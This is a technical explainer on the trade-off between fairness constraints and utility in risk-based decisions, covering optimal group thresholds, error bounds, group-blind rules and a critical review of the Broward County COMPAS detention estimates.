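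"At least as much" allows the cost to be a straight line, and Menon and Williamson give an example where it is. In their example, the attributes determine the outcome, so every person's risk is 0 or 1 and every decision the constraint changes costs the same. When they replaced the certain outcome with a probability that rises smoothly, the line became a curve. The lender's cost in the earlier example is also a straight line, because all the extra borrowers it approves from B have the same risk.

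The curve is visible but slight in some real data. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) fitted group thresholds to the Adult data set, a benchmark drawn from US census records. Tightening the permitted difference in rates from 14 points to 10 reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 80.5%. Tightening it by the same amount, from 4 points to zero, reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 79.1%.

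### Approximate limits

The middle rows of the table above use group-specific thresholds, which remain optimal whenever the constraint allows some difference between the groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted this for a limit on the gap in false positive rates, and Lipton and colleagues proved it for limits on the difference or the ratio of selection rates. Their argument is that, whatever pair of rates the best rule has, the court does best to fill each group's quota with its riskiest members. Starting from the single threshold, it therefore changes the decisions closest to the cut-off first.

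The two measures lead to different thresholds, however. A limit on the difference keeps the weighted average of the thresholds at c, as in the table, but a limit on the ratio generally doesn't. In the example, the single threshold releases 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, a ratio of 0.6. To raise the ratio to 0.8 with the least loss of utility, the court would set thresholds of about 0.45 and 0.56, which average slightly more than 0.5. It would release 56% of A and 45% of B, and detain 788 people instead of 800, because releasing one more person from each group raises the ratio. The loss equals about three crimes, compared with ten for exactly equal rates.

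### Ties

Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the distribution of risk has a positive density on the interval from 0 to 1, so every part of that range includes some people, and no single value, such as exactly 0.1, accounts for a noticeable share of them. They regard this as a weak condition because smoothing any distribution very slightly is enough to satisfy it.

The lender's figures violate it, because all its applicants fall into four risk bands. To approve 60% of each group, for example, the lender would need all 400 of A's applicants in the 5% band and 200 of the 300 in the 10% band. No risk threshold can separate those 200 from the other 100, so the lender would have to draw lots. The best common rate is also not unique. Anywhere between 50% and 70%, the marginal applicant from A has a 10% risk and the marginal applicant from B has a 30% risk. These average to the lender's break-even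 point of 20%, so every common rate in that range costs the same $100,000. This is why raising B's approvals and cutting A's turned out equally expensive.

Without ties, then, the best rule is unique and needs no randomisation. With ties, group thresholds are still optimal, but the decision maker may have to randomise among the people exactly at a threshold. Ties are common in practice, since scores such as COMPAS take only ten values. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, state the condition separately for each group. This is closer to what the proof uses, because the court has to find a threshold within each group.

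### A fixed number of detentions

Few courts could say what a detention costs in units of violent crime. Proposition 3.3 in the paper lets them avoid the question. For each c there is a detention rate f(c) such that the rule with the highest immediate utility is also the rule that

maximises E[Y d(X)] subject to E[d(X)] = f(c)

A court with room to detain 30% of defendants can simply use those places to prevent as much crime as possible. The best rule still has a single threshold without the equal-rates constraint and group-specific thresholds with it. As c rises from 0 to 1, the share of defendants detained, f(c), falls from 100% to 0%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held this share constant in their Florida estimates.

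The function f differs with and without the equal-rates requirement. In the example, both rules detain half of all defendants at c = 0.5, but this is partly coincidence. At c = 0.85, the single threshold detains 150 people, all from B. The best equal-rates rule detains only 50 from each group, because every detention from A now reduces utility. If the court had to detain 150 people at equal rates, it would detain 75 from each group. Studies of the same population can therefore report different losses depending on whether they hold c or the number of detentions constant.

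The example also shows that the proposition's stated condition is slightly too weak. If c is above 0.9, the best equal-rates rule detains nobody, because even the riskiest members of the two groups average only 0.9. Every c above 0.9 therefore gives the same detention rate, zero, and the thresholds no longer average to c. The match between c and f(c) is one-to-one if the risks within each group, not just across the whole population, cover the full range.

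### Equal false positive rates and other criteria

The theorem also covers false positive rate parity, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call predictive equality. Among people who would not commit a violent crime, the court must detain the same share of each group. The simple swap no longer works, because exchanging a low-risk person for a high-risk one changes the false positive rate.

The proof instead exchanges unequal numbers of people. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk people and releases some higher-risk people from the same group. Low-risk detainees are more likely to be harmless, so releasing a few of them allows the rule to detain a larger number of higher-risk people without changing the false positive rate. The number of harmless detainees stays the same, so the increase in detainees consists entirely of people who would have committed a crime. Utility rises, so the original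 rule was not optimal.

Zeng and colleagues reach the same result with a shorter argument based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test with a given rate of false alarms. They treat harmless detainees as a budget. Detaining a person with risk p gains p − c and uses 1 − p of the budget. The gain per unit of budget, (p − c)/(1 − p), increases with p, so the court should detain the riskiest people first, which again produces a threshold for each group.

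In the two-group example, a single threshold detains 22% of A's harmless members and 39% of B's. The best rule that equalises these rates detains about 29% of harmless members in each group, with thresholds of roughly 0.44 for A and 0.57 for B. It loses 2.6% of utility, less than half the loss under equal detention rates.

Some fairness criteria do not lead to a rule of this kind. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, consider sufficiency, which requires that, among people who receive the same decision, the event happens equally often in each group. Thresholds generally violate it, even when applied to the true risks. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) covers only the half of this requirement that applies to the people selected. The best rule then still has a cut-off for each group, but one group's cut-off can be an upper limit, so that the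 decision maker selects that group's least promising members. Statistical parity never has this effect when the decision maker maximises immediate utility.

### What the theorem assumes

The court has to know each person's true risk, but in practice it has only an estimate from a limited number of past cases. It must also estimate the thresholds that will equalise the rates. In the paper with the Adult results, Zeng and colleagues prove that estimating these thresholds can add error beyond the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A rule that equalises the rates in past records may also leave a small gap in rates among new defendants.

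But if the risks are accurate, the court can calculate the best possible trade-off from a list of risks and group labels alone, because the optimal rule depends only on a person's risk and group. Sharma and colleagues do this by trying different threshold shifts, calculating the error and the gap for each, and plotting the resulting curve. A developer can then compare a real classifier with the curve to see how much of its loss is unavoidable under the constraint.

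The recorded outcome also has to be accurate, because an error in it can reverse the theorem's conclusion about which rule has higher utility. Suppose that groups A and B in the example are equally dangerous, but heavier policing adds 20 percentage points to the recorded risk of everyone in B. A single threshold of 0.5 on recorded risk then detains members of B whose true risk is only 30%. The equal-rates rule, with recorded thresholds of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, detains people in both groups once their true risk reaches 40%. Measured by real crimes, the equal-rates rule has a utility equivalent to 80 crimes prevented, compared with 70 for the single threshold and 90 for the best rule, which detains people in both groups at a true risk of 50%. In the court's own data, the equal-rates rule would still appear worse than the single threshold, by the equivalent of ten crimes prevented.

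Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this kind of label bias is a smaller problem for violent crimes than for minor offences. They reasonably defend the data on violent crime by citing Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), who found that the racial distribution of people arrested for violent crimes is consistent with victims' reports and offenders' self-reports.

The formula also assigns the same harm, c, to every detention and counts every violent crime as equally bad. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a defendant who is the only carer for her children. Detaining her probably does more harm than most detentions. They say that letting the harm vary between people would not significantly affect the formal results, and they are right, because the court would replace c with c(x) and rank people by p − c(x) instead of p. But the unconstrained rule would then no longer have the same risk threshold for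 everyone. If detention were more harmful on average in one group, the rule with the highest utility would detain fewer of that group's members at the same level of risk, even with no fairness constraint.

Adding up p − c person by person leaves out anything that depends on the whole set of decisions. For example, a university may want a varied class as well as strong individual students, and the authors say their framework is less suited to such choices. The sum also leaves out later effects, such as how loans to a poorer community might affect its wealth over time.

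Finally, the court must be able to know each person's group and apply a different threshold to each group. The problem is harder when the rule cannot use group membership, and race-specific thresholds for detention would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

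## Further theorems on the size of the cost and on rules that cannot use group membership

To calculate exactly what equal rates cost, a court needs the whole distribution of risk in each group. If it knows only the two base rates, it can still work out a minimum number of mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier that satisfies statistical parity obeys

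error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

where a group's error rate is the share of its members about whom the classifier is wrong, in either direction. Zhao and Gordon were interested in neural networks that re-encode people's data so that nobody can recover their group from it. The bound covers those networks and every other classifier, because the proof uses only the final predictions.

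Suppose 60% of group B would commit a crime and the court detains 50% of B. However well it chooses, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate b and its detention rate. Under parity both groups have the same detention rate α, so the two error rates add up to at least

|b_A − α| + |α − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|

The last step is the triangle inequality: a detour through α can't be shorter than the direct route.

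If the two groups have base rates of 40% and 60%, their error rates must sum to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. If the constraint allows a gap of five percentage points, the minimum sum falls to 15%.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If B made up 10% of defendants, a court could meet the bound by being wrong about 20% of B and nobody in A, so it would be wrong about 2% of all defendants. In the journal version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) also construct a randomised classifier to show that the bound is tight.

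This bound is a minimum for total error, not an estimate of how much error the constraint adds. In the earlier detention example, where A's risks run from 0 to 80% and B's from 20% to 100%, the base rates are 40% and 60%, so the bound is 20%. The single threshold is wrong about 28.75% of each group, which makes the sum of the two error rates 57.5%. Requiring equal detention rates raises that sum by 2.5 percentage points, to 60%. The bound is far below both sums, and it equals the added error only if the court could otherwise predict perfectly.

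If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero. No bound that depends on base rates alone could be higher, because a perfect classifier would then detain the same share of each group and make no mistakes. But real predictions are imperfect, so equalising detention rates can still reduce accuracy. Suppose everyone in one group has a 40% risk, while in another group of the same size half the people have an 80% risk and half have none. Both base rates are 40%. The most accurate rule detains only the high-risk half of the second group, and it is right 75% of the time. To equalise detention rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, the court would also have to detain a random half of the first group, which would reduce accuracy to 70%.

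### Which combinations of accuracy and disparity are attainable

Laufer and colleagues work out every combination of accuracy and disparity that a classifier could have, given the groups' sizes and base rates. They assume that the firm knows each person's outcome in advance and can select anyone it likes, so their results are limits that no real classifier can exceed.

Take a lender with 500 applicants in each group, of whom 60% in A and 40% in B would repay.

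| Rule | A's approval rate minus B's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 20 points | 100% |
| The same, but refuse 100 of A's repayers | 0 | 90% |
| Approve all of A and none of B | 100 points | 60% |
| Approve all of B and none of A | −100 points | 40% |
| Approve exactly those who would default | −20 points | 0% |

On a graph of accuracy against disparity, the attainable region is a parallelogram. Every row except the second gives one of its corners, and the lender can reach any point inside if it can randomise.

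A lender with perfect accuracy can narrow the gap in approval rates by refusing a repayer from A or approving a defaulter from B. Each mistake narrows the gap by 0.2 points, so closing the 20-point gap takes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives the same figure, an average error of 10%. A model with 95% accuracy must have a gap of at least 10 points, but a model with 90% accuracy or less could in principle have none.

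The general formula uses a measure of utility, U, which is the share of repayers the lender approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves. The weight λ reflects how much harm a bad loan does. Let n_A and n_B be the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and b_A and b_B the shares who would repay, with b_A the larger. A rule with no disparity and at least the current rule's utility exists exactly when the current utility is no higher than

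U* = 1 − k(b_A − b_B), where k = min(n_A/n₊, λn_B/n₋)

The two terms inside the minimum are the prices of the two kinds of mistake, per unit of gap removed, and the lender uses the cheaper one. In the example λ is 1 and k is 1, so U* is 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. Above U*, the smallest possible gap is (b_A − b_B) − (1 − U)/k. (The theorem as printed has a different expression here, but this is the one that follows from the proof.)

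Laufer and colleagues use the result against firms that might blame unequal base rates for a disparity. Few models are accurate enough for the limit to apply, so base rates alone are a poor excuse. But the result doesn't show that a particular firm could find a better model, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable models can't reach every point in the region. The court in the detention example is right 71.25% of the time, far below the 90% at which the limit starts to apply. It still can't equalise detention rates without losing accuracy, because it already makes the best use of its information.

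### Accuracy and utility can move in opposite directions

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. This is badly misleading for the lender in the first example, who loses $4,000 by approving a bad loan but forgoes only $1,000 by rejecting a good one.

| Rule | Approval rates in A and B | Accuracy | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 20% | 70% and 50% | 71.5% | $750,000 |
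| Best rule with equal rates | 70% and 70% | 75.5% | $650,000 |
| Approve everyone | 100% and 100% | 79.5% | −$50,000 |

None of the lender's applicants has a risk above 50%, so each extra approval is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Equal approval rates make the lender's decisions more accurate, and the most accurate rule approves everybody, which satisfies parity. But equal rates cost the lender $100,000 in immediate utility, and approving everybody loses money.

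A report that parity costs "no accuracy" therefore reveals little about the utility lost, unless the two kinds of mistake do about equal harm. Zhao and Gordon's bound shares this limitation, since it counts mistakes without pricing them. The measure used by Laufer and colleagues can avoid it. If π is the share of all applicants who would repay, and c is the probability of repayment at which a loan breaks even, then setting

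λ = c(1 − π) / (π(1 − c))

makes U rank rules in the same order as immediate utility. For this lender c is 0.8 and λ is about 1.03. Defaulters are only about a fifth of the applicants, but each one costs four times as much as a repayer brings in.

### The best rule when group membership is hidden

The Corbett-Davies theorem assumes that the court may set its thresholds by group. Menon and Williamson drop that assumption. They measure performance by a weighted count of false positives and false negatives, which is equivalent to immediate utility. For a limit on the difference in detention rates, their result implies that the court should detain a person with attributes x if their risk is above

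c + λ(q(x) − w)

Here q(x) is the probability that someone with attributes x belongs to B, w is B's share of all defendants, and λ is now a number that the court raises until the gap is small enough. If B has the higher detention rate, λ is positive and a person's threshold rises with q(x). When the attributes include group membership, q(x) is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to one threshold per group.

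Menon and Williamson suggest building such a rule by training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining their outputs. Changing λ doesn't require retraining either model. Later work extends the approach to more than two possible decisions. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, adjust an existing model's predictions according to predicted group membership. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives optimal rules both with and without access to the group.

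In a variant of the detention example, with 800 people in each group and c at 0.5, the court cannot see group membership but knows where people live. At every level of risk, 80% of A's members live in the north of the city and 80% of B's live in the south, and an address does not affect whether someone will commit a crime. The best rule with equal detention rates then has a threshold of 33% for northerners and 67% for southerners.

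| | Single threshold | Group thresholds | Group hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained from A | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Detained from B | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Crimes prevented | 570 | 560 | 542 |
| Utility lost | – | 5.9% | 16.3% |

Equal detention rates lead to 10 more crimes if the court can see the groups and 28 more if it can't. When it can't see them, the court has to move its thresholds further because the changes often affect the wrong people. Of the 167 northerners it newly detains, 33 belong to B, the group whose detention rate it was trying to reduce. It also detains a northern member of B with a 40% risk while releasing a southern member of B with a 60% risk.

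The result is even stranger if the court doesn't know addresses either, so that its only clue to a person's group is the risk itself. Everyone above 80% belongs to B and everyone below 20% belongs to A. The best rule with equal rates keeps the 50% threshold for people in between, but it releases everyone whose risk is between 80% and 90% and detains everyone whose risk is between 10% and 20%. This leads to 70 more crimes than the single threshold.

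### How the cost depends on alignment

Menon and Williamson also give a formula for the loss. Apart from ties, it is the average of |p − c| over all defendants, with a value of zero for those whose decision the constraint doesn't change. When addresses are known, the constraint changes 333 decisions, and these defendants' risks differ from c by an average of 8.3 percentage points. Multiplying these numbers gives the 28 crimes.

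The number of decisions that must change depends on how closely the target (the outcome the rule predicts) is aligned with group membership. In one illustration, each person has a value x, and these values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. People with x above 0 are qualified, and people with x above t belong to the sensitive group. If t is 0, the qualified people and the sensitive group are identical, so any rule that selects the same share of the group and of everyone else is wrong about half of all people. If t is 0.5, the group contains only half of the qualified people. The best rule with equal selection rates then selects a third of the group and a third of everyone else, and is wrong about one person in six.

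When the target and the group are only weakly aligned, or the visible attributes reveal very little about the group, the best unconstrained rule may already satisfy the limit, in which case the constraint does not reduce utility. For the court without addresses, risk alone reveals enough about the group to create a large gap, but not enough to close it without a large loss of utility.

### Treating people differently through proxies

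Some researchers hoped to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact by using group labels to train a classifier but withholding them when it makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes and argue that they achieve less than they appear to.

If the other attributes fully reveal a person's group, a flexible enough classifier can infer the group and in effect apply a separate threshold to each one. It then makes the same decisions as a rule that uses group membership openly, and Lipton and colleagues see no reason for it to be treated with less suspicion under the law.

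If the attributes only partly reveal group membership, the blind classifier favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. Lipton and colleagues prove that such a classifier can't be more accurate than explicit group thresholds. If both rules select the same share of each group, the explicit rule already makes the most accurate selection within each group, so the blind rule can match its accuracy only by choosing the same people. The proof also holds for immediate utility.

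They illustrate the problem with 2,000 simulated hiring records, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. The women averaged about five years of work experience and the men about eleven. The women also had longer hair. The simulated employer considered only experience, not hair length, and a candidate with about ten years of experience had an even chance of being hired.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Women's hiring rate as a share of men's |
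|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96% | 26% |
| Trained for equal rates, gender hidden | 74% | 105% |

The second classifier, trained with a method by Zafar and colleagues, came close to equal rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience to be hired otherwise.

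Most of the drop in accuracy comes from parity itself and would occur even with explicit thresholds. The simulation's formulas imply that the employer hired about 54% of the men and 15% of the women. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, no classifier with equal rates could exceed about 80% accuracy on such data. Parity therefore made roughly 16 of the 22 points of loss unavoidable, and hiding gender and any shortcomings of the training method together account for at most about six.

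Hair length is an artificial example, but Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining attributes, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, the constrained classifier changed 43 admissions to rejections, and five of these applicants were women whose records looked more like men's.

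That classifier raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest the method could reach. Explicit thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could bring the ratio to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. A decision maker who uses explicit thresholds can also guarantee that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would otherwise have had, which the blind method can't do. The blind method also gives developers an incentive to collect attributes like hair length, which help identify someone's group but are irrelevant to the job.

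The reordering is a property of the best possible group-blind rule, so better training would not remove it. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved a similar result for numerical predictions, such as a candidate's salary. With two groups, the best group-blind prediction under parity depends on two numbers, the ordinary prediction and an estimate of group membership, and in general it doesn't keep candidates in their original order. They also showed that when an employer raises its hiring standard and hires fewer people, the best group-blind rule may accept a candidate whom it rejected under the more lenient standard.

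## The Broward County data: what equal detention rates would cost

Equal detention rates usually reduce immediate utility, but how much depends on the defendants' risks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss for Broward County, Florida. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a risk tool the county's courts consulted.

### COMPAS and the ProPublica investigation

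Northpointe, a private company, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that does not use race as an input. Most people who entered the Broward County jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software gave them three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

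In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They searched court records for new charges, matching people by name and date of birth. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years.

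| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Northpointe defended the tool with figures like those in the last row, which show that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica answered that the results look different "from the perspective of the defendants", particularly those the tool wrongly flagged. Both sides had their facts right. The two standards conflict for any imperfect tool when base rates differ, as they did here.

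The first row shows the statistical disparate impact. Among black defendants, 41% received low scores, compared with 65% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.63.

### How the 2017 study estimated the cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated risk with their own model because the COMPAS scores take only ten values and Northpointe had not fitted them to Broward County. They trained the model on 3,377 black and white defendants to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using attributes that included age, sex and number of prior convictions, but not race. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes and converts the total into a probability. They then used Platt scaling to adjust the probabilities to match the observed frequencies more closely.

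They compared the model with COMPAS by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The new model scored 0.75 and COMPAS 0.73, so both ranked about three in four such pairs correctly. Adding race to the new model did not improve it.

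The researchers then fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, about the share whose COMPAS score for violence was 5 or more. For each fairness constraint, they looked for the thresholds that would detain 30% of defendants, satisfy the constraint and prevent as much violent crime as possible. They used race at this stage by letting the thresholds differ between black and white defendants. They trained the model and chose the thresholds on a random 70% of the data and measured the results on the other 30%. They did this 100 times and averaged the results.

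| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar records (conditional parity) | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative to a single threshold that also detains 30% of defendants. "Low risk" means only that the single threshold would have released the person, so many of these detainees are just below it. For conditional parity, the researchers sorted defendants into those with no prior convictions, one or two, three or four, and five or more. This constraint reduces utility less because it lets the court detain more people from a group in which long records are more common.

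The single threshold, however, detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The release rates are 60% and 82%, a gap of 22 percentage points and a ratio of 0.73. An employer whose selection rates had that ratio would fail the four-fifths rule.

The 17% figure follows almost directly from these detention rates. Of every 1,000 people in the sample, about 568 are black and 432 are white. To detain 30% of each group, the court would have to detain about 52 more white defendants and release roughly as many black defendants. The 52 additional white defendants are 17% of the 300 people detained.

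The paper doesn't convert the 9% into a number of crimes, but it can be roughly estimated. About 16% of the people in ProPublica's file on violent offences had a violent arrest within two years, and a COMPAS cut-off of 5 missed nearly half of them. At those rates, about 160 of every 1,000 defendants would later be arrested for violence, and the single threshold would release about 75 of them. A 9% increase in that number is about seven people. So for every 1,000 defendants, the court would release about 50 people it would otherwise have detained and detain 50 lower-risk people in their place, and about seven more of the people it released would be arrested for violence within two years.

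A looser constraint would increase violent crime much less. To raise the ratio of release rates from 0.73 to 0.8 while still detaining 30% of defendants, the court would release about 63% of black defendants and 79% of white defendants. That closes a little over a quarter of the gap. Closing the first part of a gap adds the least crime, so violent crime should rise by at most about 2.5%. If the increase grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, as in the earlier two-group example, it would be under 1%.

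### Infra-marginality

One threshold produces such different detention rates because a larger share of the county's black defendants have high estimated risks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute this partly to prior arrests, which are more common among black defendants and strongly predict reoffending. They argue that a gap in detention rates is therefore poor evidence of whether the court holds both groups to the same standard.

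Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It comes from research on discrimination by human decision makers, such as police officers deciding which cars to search. To learn whether an officer applies a lower standard of suspicion to one group, a researcher would ideally look at marginal drivers, who gave the officer barely enough reason to search. But the researcher usually sees only totals and averages, which also depend on drivers far above the threshold.

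The two simulated populations mentioned earlier illustrate the problem: although their average risks are equal, a single threshold gives one of them a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate. A smaller example with invented figures shows that the gap can even change direction:

| | Risks in the group | Average risk | Detained at a 50% threshold | Detained at a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
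| First group | Half at 20%, half at 40% | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Second group | Three-quarters at 20%, a quarter at 60% | 30% | 25% | 25% |

Both columns of detention rates come from a court that treats equally risky people identically. Yet the second group appears to face discrimination at the higher threshold, and the first group appears to at the lower one. Unequal treatment can also produce equal detention rates. A Broward County judge who detained 30% of each group would be jailing white defendants at risk levels for which black defendants go free. An auditor can read an algorithm's threshold directly instead of inferring it from detention rates.

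This is a good argument against treating a gap in rates as proof of a double standard. It is a weaker defence of the gap, because it takes the risk estimates as given. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that an algorithm can't alter the risk scores, which reflect features of the county's population. But estimated risks also depend on which attributes the developer includes. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied other pretrial records from the same county and found that data on defendants' neighbourhoods hardly improved the predictions but substantially widened the gaps between races in risk scores and false positive rates. A developer could have left out the neighbourhood data and produced a smaller gap with almost no loss of predictive accuracy.

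### Problems with the sample

The study used ProPublica's data, which contained an error. Barenstein (2019) found it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the dates when defendants took the COMPAS questionnaire. ProPublica stopped collecting criminal records at the start of April 2016, so nobody who took the questionnaire after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the later defendants who had not reoffended but kept the ones who had. This left 998 too many reoffenders in its main file and raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

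The error doesn't change ProPublica's well-known false positive rates, which were calculated only from people who had not reoffended. Barenstein found the same error in the data on violent offences, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe using the same rule to choose their sample, which included people who either spent two years at liberty without a violent arrest or had a violent arrest within two years. The error inflates the estimated amount of crime but may not greatly affect the percentage increase. In the main file, the surplus reoffenders had almost the same mix of high and low scores as the other reoffenders. If that also holds for violent offences, the crime estimates are too high by a similar proportion under both detention rules, and much of the error cancels out.

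A second problem, harder to dismiss, is that the 2017 study almost certainly used a file that wrongly leaves people out. After ProPublica's usual exclusions, its published file on violent offences contains 1,918 black and 1,459 white defendants, which add up to exactly the 3,377 in the study. Barenstein points out in a footnote that this file omits everybody whose only new arrests were for non-violent offences. They should have been counted as people who did not commit a violent crime. In a larger data set that ProPublica used for some of its other tables, 11% of people had a new violent arrest, compared with 16% in the published file.

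The omission probably makes equal detention rates look more harmful than they are. Someone with a long record is more likely to have a new arrest of any kind, so many of the missing people would have had fairly high risk scores without turning violent. Leaving them out makes a high score look like a better sign of violence than it is, which exaggerates the harm of overriding the model's ranking. Only a new analysis of the full data would show how much this matters.

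The results are also imprecise, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. In the whole sample, equal detention rates would mean releasing about 170 detainees and detaining 170 other people. On the rough figures above, the 9% increase corresponds to a difference of about 22 violent arrests between these two sets of people. Chance could easily move that difference by a dozen arrests in either direction, which would put the increase anywhere from about 4% to 14%. Repeating the split 100 times averages out the variation between splits, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of defendants.

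Other choices limit what the estimate covers. The sample leaves out Hispanic defendants and everyone else whom the sheriff's office recorded as neither black nor white. It also leaves out people who had less than two years at liberty because they were in custody, unless they were arrested for a new violent offense. The outcome is measured over two years, but a case may reach trial much sooner, so the 9% is not a forecast of crime by people awaiting trial. All the data come from one county, and equal detention rates would increase crime less in a county where black and white defendants had more similar records.

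### Is violent arrest a fair measure of violent crime?

The court wants to prevent violent crimes, but the data record only arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that arrests for violent crimes are a less biased record than arrests for minor offences. Police also have less discretion over arrests for robbery than for possessing a small amount of drugs.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this defence more directly in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police reports of violent incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. The data included about 9,000 murders, 100,000 robberies and 2.7 million simple assaults. For each type of crime, they compared how often the police arrested black and white offenders.

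Police arrested white and black offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mainly because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against black victims, and that residents with a long experience of discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate.

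These findings support the 2017 study on the point most important to its estimate, since they give no sign that police are more likely to arrest black people for the same violent crime. If Broward County followed the pattern for robbery and assault, arrests would understate the risk that black defendants pose, and equal detention rates would increase actual crime by more than recorded crime. But Florida was not among the 16 states, and a difference that arises mostly between places might not appear within one county. The police reports also omit unreported crimes.

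Fogliato and colleagues are more sceptical of arrest data than this summary might suggest. When they controlled for other features of the crime, the apparent effect of race changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. Arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence. A model trained on arrests can therefore badly underestimate the risk of some offenders, such as sex offenders, whatever their race.

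### The claim that the cost is overstated

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject the idea that greater fairness means more crime. They argue from the Broward County data that ordinary prediction models enlarge the racial gap already in the data, and that a constraint that appears to reduce accuracy may only be correcting for biased arrests.

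For the first argument, they report a disparate impact ratio of 0.48 in the original data and 0.38 in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on it. These ratios are far lower than the 0.73 from the 2017 study because they compare rates of the adverse label instead of the beneficial one. They are the inverses of figures given in a footnote, which says black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. Measured the same way, the single threshold in the 2017 study has a ratio of 18/40, or 0.45, which is between the two.

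The increase from 2.07 to 2.66 is real, but the "original data" here are COMPAS's own scores, divided into high and low. The regression was therefore trained to reproduce COMPAS's output, and the increase doesn't show that COMPAS made the bias in its own training data worse. Some increase is also expected when a model turns probabilities into yes-or-no labels. The most accurate model gives every defendant of a certain type the label that most of them have, so a type with 60% labeled high-risk goes to 100%, and a type with 40% goes to zero. This can widen differences between groups even if the outcome is free of bias.

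Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that being black raises a person's risk score by 12% to 19% compared with otherwise similar people, and interpret this as a causal effect. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix include age, sex, marital status and custody status, and no count of prior arrests or convictions. This omission is serious because prior arrests are the main explanation that Corbett-Davies and colleagues offer for the difference in risk.

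For the second argument, they trained a series of models with increasingly strict limits on the gap between groups, then compared the most accurate model with one that had almost equal rates. Accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. These percentages appear to measure agreement with the COMPAS label. To check the predictions against actual reoffending, the researchers used Barenstein's corrected version of the ProPublica data, which counts a new arrest for any offence. False negatives fell from 63 to 2 among black people and from 27 to 1 among others. False positives rose from 107 to 250 among black people and from 124 to 171 among others.

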